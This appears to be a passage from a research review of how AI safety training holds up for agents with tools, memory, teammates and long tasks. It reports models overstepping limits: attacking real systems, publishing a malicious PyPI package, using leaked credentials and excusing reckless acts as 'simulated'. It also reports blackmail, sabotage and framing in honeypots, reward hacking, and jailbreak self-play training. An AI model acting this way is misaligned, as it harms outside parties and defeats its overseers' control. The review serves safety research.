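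The researchers considered three explanations for the misconduct. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, other training might have done so, or the safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with habits from pretraining. They favour the third. Misconduct was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so the safety training seems to have applied partly to the character called Claude. Further reinforcement learning also reduced misconduct, which would be odd if the rewards had caused it.

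They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several sets of example transcripts. The table shows the average rate of misconduct in three honeypots: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining to misbehave in similar honeypots | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of the reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
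| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice transcripts are ordinary chats in which the user has to make the decision and the model has no tools. Training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on situations like the test. So the chat format alone cannot explain why the original safety training fell short. The content of the chats mattered too, in particular whether the answers gave good reasons.

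Training on situations like the test lowered the honeypot scores but did not improve the model's conduct in a broader automated audit. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on more varied material.

Kutasov and colleagues also varied the reinforcement-learning environments, most of which originally contained a harmful request from a user. They kept the request but added tool definitions and more complex background instructions. The tools did not help with the request, and the model still had only a user to talk to. Even so, its conduct in the honeypots improved faster than it had with the original environments, an effect the researchers describe as small but significant.

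These experiments show that good conduct learned in chat can fail when a model has tools, and that fairly simple changes to training can reduce the failure. They did not test persistent memory or teams of agents, and low scores on the three honeypots don't rule out misconduct in other situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while working as agents.

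### The same agent with and without a memory

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent becomes less safe as it accumulates harmless memories. Counting mistakes over time would not answer this, because the agent's tasks may change too. When the researchers ran an email assistant on a real mailbox from Enron, the American energy company, violations increased with or without a memory, as Enron neared collapse and its emails became more sensitive.

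The researchers therefore kept the test requests fixed and varied only the memory. They built up each agent's memory from a stream of office work, such as about 4,000 interactions at an invented medical practice. After every 200 interactions, they gave the agent the same 40 requests, without saving its answers to memory. They also ran each request with no memory. A violation counted as memory-induced if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content came from the memory.

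The rate of memory-induced violations rose to between 30 and 50 percent in the two invented offices with memory systems that search widely through old records, but stayed at about 10 to 20 percent with a system that kept only recent material. These rates overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the researchers had picked requests that caused trouble in a pilot run. Violations also rose with randomly chosen requests, but the rates were lower. The count leaves out cases where memory made an answer safer, so it does not measure the net effect.

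In one example, the memory system processed two emails about severance pay, one promising an employee £15,000 and the other a colleague £25,000. It condensed them into a note that European staff receive £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Memory systems that often retrieved such summaries tended to cause more violations than those that retrieved the original text.

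The trained memories described earlier may have the same problem. Their rewards depend on correct answers, finished tasks or useful summaries, and none of them penalizes a model for using a true fact with the wrong person. A model that told one patient about another's treatment could receive the full reward if the question asked for that treatment.

The researchers also tested agents that keep notes in plain files and have access to a developer's computer. Each of the 20 tests included a note with a step that would expose a password or other credential. The researchers changed only the amount of unrelated, harmless material around the note, up to 20,000 tokens. Violations increased with more of this material in all seven combinations of model and harness, and no agent pointed out the unsafe step. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 10 percent in one harness and reached 30 percent in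 another. The difference is only four of the 20 tests, but it fits other evidence that results from one harness may not hold in another.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) tests the harder case of misleading memories. On average, the models tested behaved unsafely in 75.9 percent of cases in the first round and 80.1 percent in the third. When users also gave biased feedback, the rate rose from 71.6 to 87.8 percent. Adding safety instructions to the prompt reduced the first-round rate from 76.2 to 55.5 percent when the model only answered questions, but did not help at all when it carried out workflows. Claude 4 showed a similar difference between conversation and work as an agent.

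*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that even true personal information in a model's memory can distort its safety behaviour.

### The same model alone and in a group

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies. The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds, and every agent rated how acceptable the harmful action was, from 1 to 7. In personal dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five, all six models gave higher ratings in groups, though GPT-4.1's increase was clear only in groups of three. Across the models, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. Ratings for impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that kills one person to save many, did not change significantly.

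People disagree about whether sacrificing one person to save five is wrong, so higher ratings aren't necessarily worse conduct. But they do show that results from testing one copy of a model can fail to hold for three copies together. The groups also had six rounds to reconsider, so some of the shift may come from longer deliberation. And the agents only rated actions, which is weak evidence about what they would do.

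*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies how language-model agents act in teams of two to ten. In economics, moral hazard means taking less care when others share the loss. The agents could make a query, and the team succeeded only if every agent's final action was correct. One model made the query 96 percent of the time even in teams of ten. In another set of results, the query rate fell from 47.8 percent in pairs to 17.6 percent in teams of ten.

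That fall may reflect a lack of skill rather than shirking. The share of correctly formatted responses fell with it, from 44.4 to 12.7 percent, so the agents may simply have found the larger setting confusing. Small error rates also add up, for example when agents pass numbers to one another. In the reliable teams of ten, each agent was right 96 percent of the time, but all ten were right only 68.9 percent of the time.

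### Early and late in a long task

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The incidents involved seven runs of 10 to 34 hours, each with a single model working alone.

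In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. The model kept writing that the internet it was using was simulated.

To see how this stated belief developed, Anthropic paused the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The harness had compacted the model's context twice during the run.

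| Point in the run | Answers that admitted possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after the model chose its plan (about action 70) | up to about 88% |
| Action 250 | about 15% |
| After the first compaction (about action 870) | near zero |
| After the second compaction (about action 1,690) | about 40%, then about 30% |

The model had seen far more evidence of a real internet by action 870 than by action 70, so its answers moved in the opposite direction from the evidence. Anthropic notes the sudden changes after compaction but does not explain them. The first summary may have recorded the simulation as an established fact, while the second did not. If so, a developer who trains compaction would need to check that summaries preserve the model's doubts as well as its progress.

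Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then reran the model from points close to a harmful action. The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 55 percent after one turn of its own work and 40 percent after three. In a short safety test, the rule usually appears close to the decision, so the test could make a model look much more obedient than it would be hours into a job.

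### What the incidents show about realism

In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they mistook the systems for part of the exercise. It now considers the models' reasoning biased. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the results of its actions one at a time, they judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly made that judgment about roughly 1 percent of the results.

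Better evidence that the target was real had little effect on whether the model went ahead. At one decision point, adding signs of a real internet raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was live and public stopped the model from taking its original route, and in 22 percent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

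Training may have contributed to this bias. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that guesses it is in one is usually right. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying that the website or program was simulated. For example, it justified paying with a colleague's credit card by saying it was in a sandbox. But this behaviour became rarer as training went on, and Anthropic found no single cause for the bias.

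More realistic environments would probably not have prevented all four incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When asked during the attack, it said the company was real 89 percent of the time and that it had permission 75 percent of the time. Adding proof that the business was years old changed almost nothing. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of reruns in which the model touched the system from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and a firm message from the operator reduced it to zero. This model needed practice checking whether it had permission, which a developer could provide in a simulation.

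The models also had no good way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its target by accident and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the harness prevented this. Anthropic reran another of the models with an option to end an impossible task without penalty. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of its target shutting down.

Realism is an even harder problem in tests. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was fake, so the results can't show whether they would have stopped in a real system. Anthropic also considers it a problem that a model thinks harmful actions are acceptable in a simulation, since it may mistake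 a real system for a simulated one.

### Training against an attacker

The clearest examples so far of training for safe conduct with a second agent come from self-play between an attacker and a defender. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both roles. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to mislead the defender. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning, and a separate model judges the exchange. Leaving out a small term for format, and with both parts of the game reward given a weight of 1, the defender earns the following.

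| Request | Defender's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +2 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmless answer without refusing | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −2 |
| Harmless | Helps safely | +2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0 |

Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker wins by getting either a harmful answer or a needless refusal.

Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simpler version of the game, in which a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so no attack can push a perfect defender's score below zero. The guarantee holds only if both players reach their best possible strategies, and it relies on the judge's opinion of what is safe. The game consists of one request and one answer, so the proof doesn't extend to a note the attacker leaves for a later session.

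Self-play worked better than training on a fixed set of attacks. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 74.2 percent of the time against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before this training. Training only the defender on fixed attacks reduced this to 50.5 percent, and self-play reduced it to 37.2 percent. Both methods also included training on ordinary conversations, and they took about the same total time in a test on another model. Without the ordinary conversations, self-play took 44 to 48 percent longer.

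An attacker that has to adapt to a changing defender also uses a wider range of tactics. Against a fixed defender, one tactic made up 86.3 percent of the attacker's attacks, while in self-play no tactic made up more than 30 percent.

The improvement was smaller against attacks that extend over several turns. For the same model, self-play lowered the success rate from 21.8 to 10.8 percent for an attack that refines a single prompt, but only from 76 to 66 percent for a multi-turn attack. Two smaller Qwen models showed the same pattern. All these tests used chat, so they provide no direct evidence about memory or teamwork.

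No published experiment seems to train a model against planted memories in this way. The closest is CoReMem's training with memories from the wrong project. A memory version of the attacker game would also need harmless notes, for the same reason that Liu and colleagues need harmless requests. Otherwise, the model could win by ignoring its memory. MemHarness's model came close to ignoring its memory in the simulated shop, where it rejected most of the lessons that applied.

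### Broad dispositions or learned contexts

Some researchers expect good conduct to generalize broadly. If training can give a model a general disposition to be honest and respect limits, a developer doesn't have to train on every combination of memory, partners and harness. The advice transcripts support this view, since 3 million tokens of chat changed how a model behaved with tools. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also supports this view. It reports that training on realistic scenarios improved conduct on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas used in training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

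The opposing view is that a model learns how to behave in particular kinds of situation, and that a new kind needs its own training. Claude 4's failures with tools support this, as does Sonnet 4.5's misconduct in situations very unlike the honeypots it had trained on. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines alignment midtraining, which uses documents to teach a model about good AI behaviour before its later training. According to a summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the effects often did not survive further training or carry over to more realistic tests.

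Part of the disagreement comes from treating "safety training" as one thing. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about Claude's principles kept their effect through later reinforcement learning, while OpenAI found the opposite with a similar method. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models with identical final training can adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. How far good conduct generalizes therefore depends on what the model has learned about the reasons for it, and a developer can't infer this from the amount of training.

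None of the evidence above for broad generalization shows good conduct carrying over to an agent with months of its own notes or to a large team of agents. The tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that it may not, but the researchers could not vary the safety training of the models they used. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on ordinary safety environments and the other on the same environments with a memory, and then give both the same requests as their memories grow.

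Until someone runs that test, developers have good reason to include each new condition in at least some of their safety training. The additions can be simple. The tools that Anthropic added to its chats helped even though they were nonfunctional. Similarly, a developer could fill an agent's memory with old, harmless notes without running hundreds of sessions to produce them.

Anthropic's experience shows the risk of leaving such training out. It had built environments in which a real obstacle makes the task impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. It trained Mythos 5 both with and without them, and released the version without them because its employees found it more usable. It now calls that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers started from a point midway through training and scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The average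 was 5.2 at the start, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in a version trained with more of these environments. The released model was also trained with a new penalty for needless clarifying questions, so the environments may not explain the whole difference.

### When a realistic environment rewards misconduct

Training a model in a particular setting can make its conduct there worse if the scoring is flawed. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in coding environments also began to misbehave in other ways, such as by sabotaging safety research. This is called emergent misalignment, meaning that training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other, untrained kinds.

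Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, and told it about some ways to cheat. The model learned to cheat almost every time. It then behaved worse in unrelated tests, including one in which it could frame a colleague to gain influence. Models trained on a version without the loopholes showed no such change.

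Both studies found that inoculation prompting largely prevents the spread. This method changes the training prompt to tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this particular environment, so the model cheats there but doesn't appear to learn that it is the kind of system that cheats. It may not work for every model, since another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

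Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model with about 56,000 documents that describe cheating in training as a useful way to find faults. Afterwards the model spoke approvingly of it, even when challenged. But once the model had learned to cheat, it scored higher for misalignment than it did without the documents, at 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five. Interviewing this model about its values before it learned to cheat would have given a false picture of how that training would change it.

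Anthropic found a similar danger in longer agentic tasks. It deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The variant carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

A flawed grader can reward more kinds of misconduct when models have memory or work in teams. An orchestrator can get extra reward for using subagents that do nothing useful, and a model trained over a series of episodes can leave a fault in place to get reward from it later. No experiment has shown whether these habits lead to wider misconduct, as cheating on tests does. Persistent memory could also weaken inoculation prompting, in which the prompt permits a trick in one environment. A note describing the trick could remain in memory during a later session where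 nobody has permitted it.
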